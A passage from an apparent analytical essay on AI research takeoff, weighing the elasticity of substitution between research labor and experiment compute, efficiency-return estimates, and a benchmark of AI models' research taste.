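How much this matters depends on whether additional thought can replace experiments. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If it is near zero, neither input is of any use without the other. If it is above 1, plenty of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. Tadepalli cites a study in which Whitfill and Wu get two very different estimates from AI companies' data. They estimate an elasticity of 2.58 when they count all research compute, and −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable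 from zero, when they count only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

Suppose a laboratory's research labor grows 100-fold while its compute for experiments stays the same, and both matter equally at the start. Its research output grows about 35-fold if the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute is 2.58, and not at all if the elasticity is zero. Almost any forecast of how strong the feedback will be falls between those two results.

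Past efficiency gains came from growth in both experiment compute and research staff. If research effort includes both, then by Tadepalli's figures it grew about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.80. Tadepalli uses the higher growth rate as the top of his range. At his central estimate of efficiency progress, that rate is enough to rule out an explosion.

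Better research taste could loosen the constraint, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures taste by the experiment compute needed to reach a given score, so a model that matches a human expert with half the compute has twice the expert's taste. On eight research problems, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had 2.3 times the taste of the best human expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A separate AI wrote the code, so the test isolates skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

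Measured by compute saved, the models' taste has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. When taste is measured by final scores instead, it shows no acceleration and doubles every 14.6 months. Compute saved matters more to a laboratory short of chips, but this result comes from only eight problems, each with a fixed question. The models showed weaker taste in Owen and Bye's test, where they had to find their own approach.

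Laboratories could also turn to research that needs less compute, as Lifland expects them to once AI labor is plentiful. Whether they can depends partly on the shape of task curves. If an improvement helps small models in the same way as large ones, AI researchers can test thousands of ideas on small models and extrapolate the results. For abilities that small models lack entirely, a small experiment may show no effect, and the laboratory has to test the idea at close to full scale. Sudden gains on single tasks could therefore slow takeoff, because the research that leads to them would need more compute.
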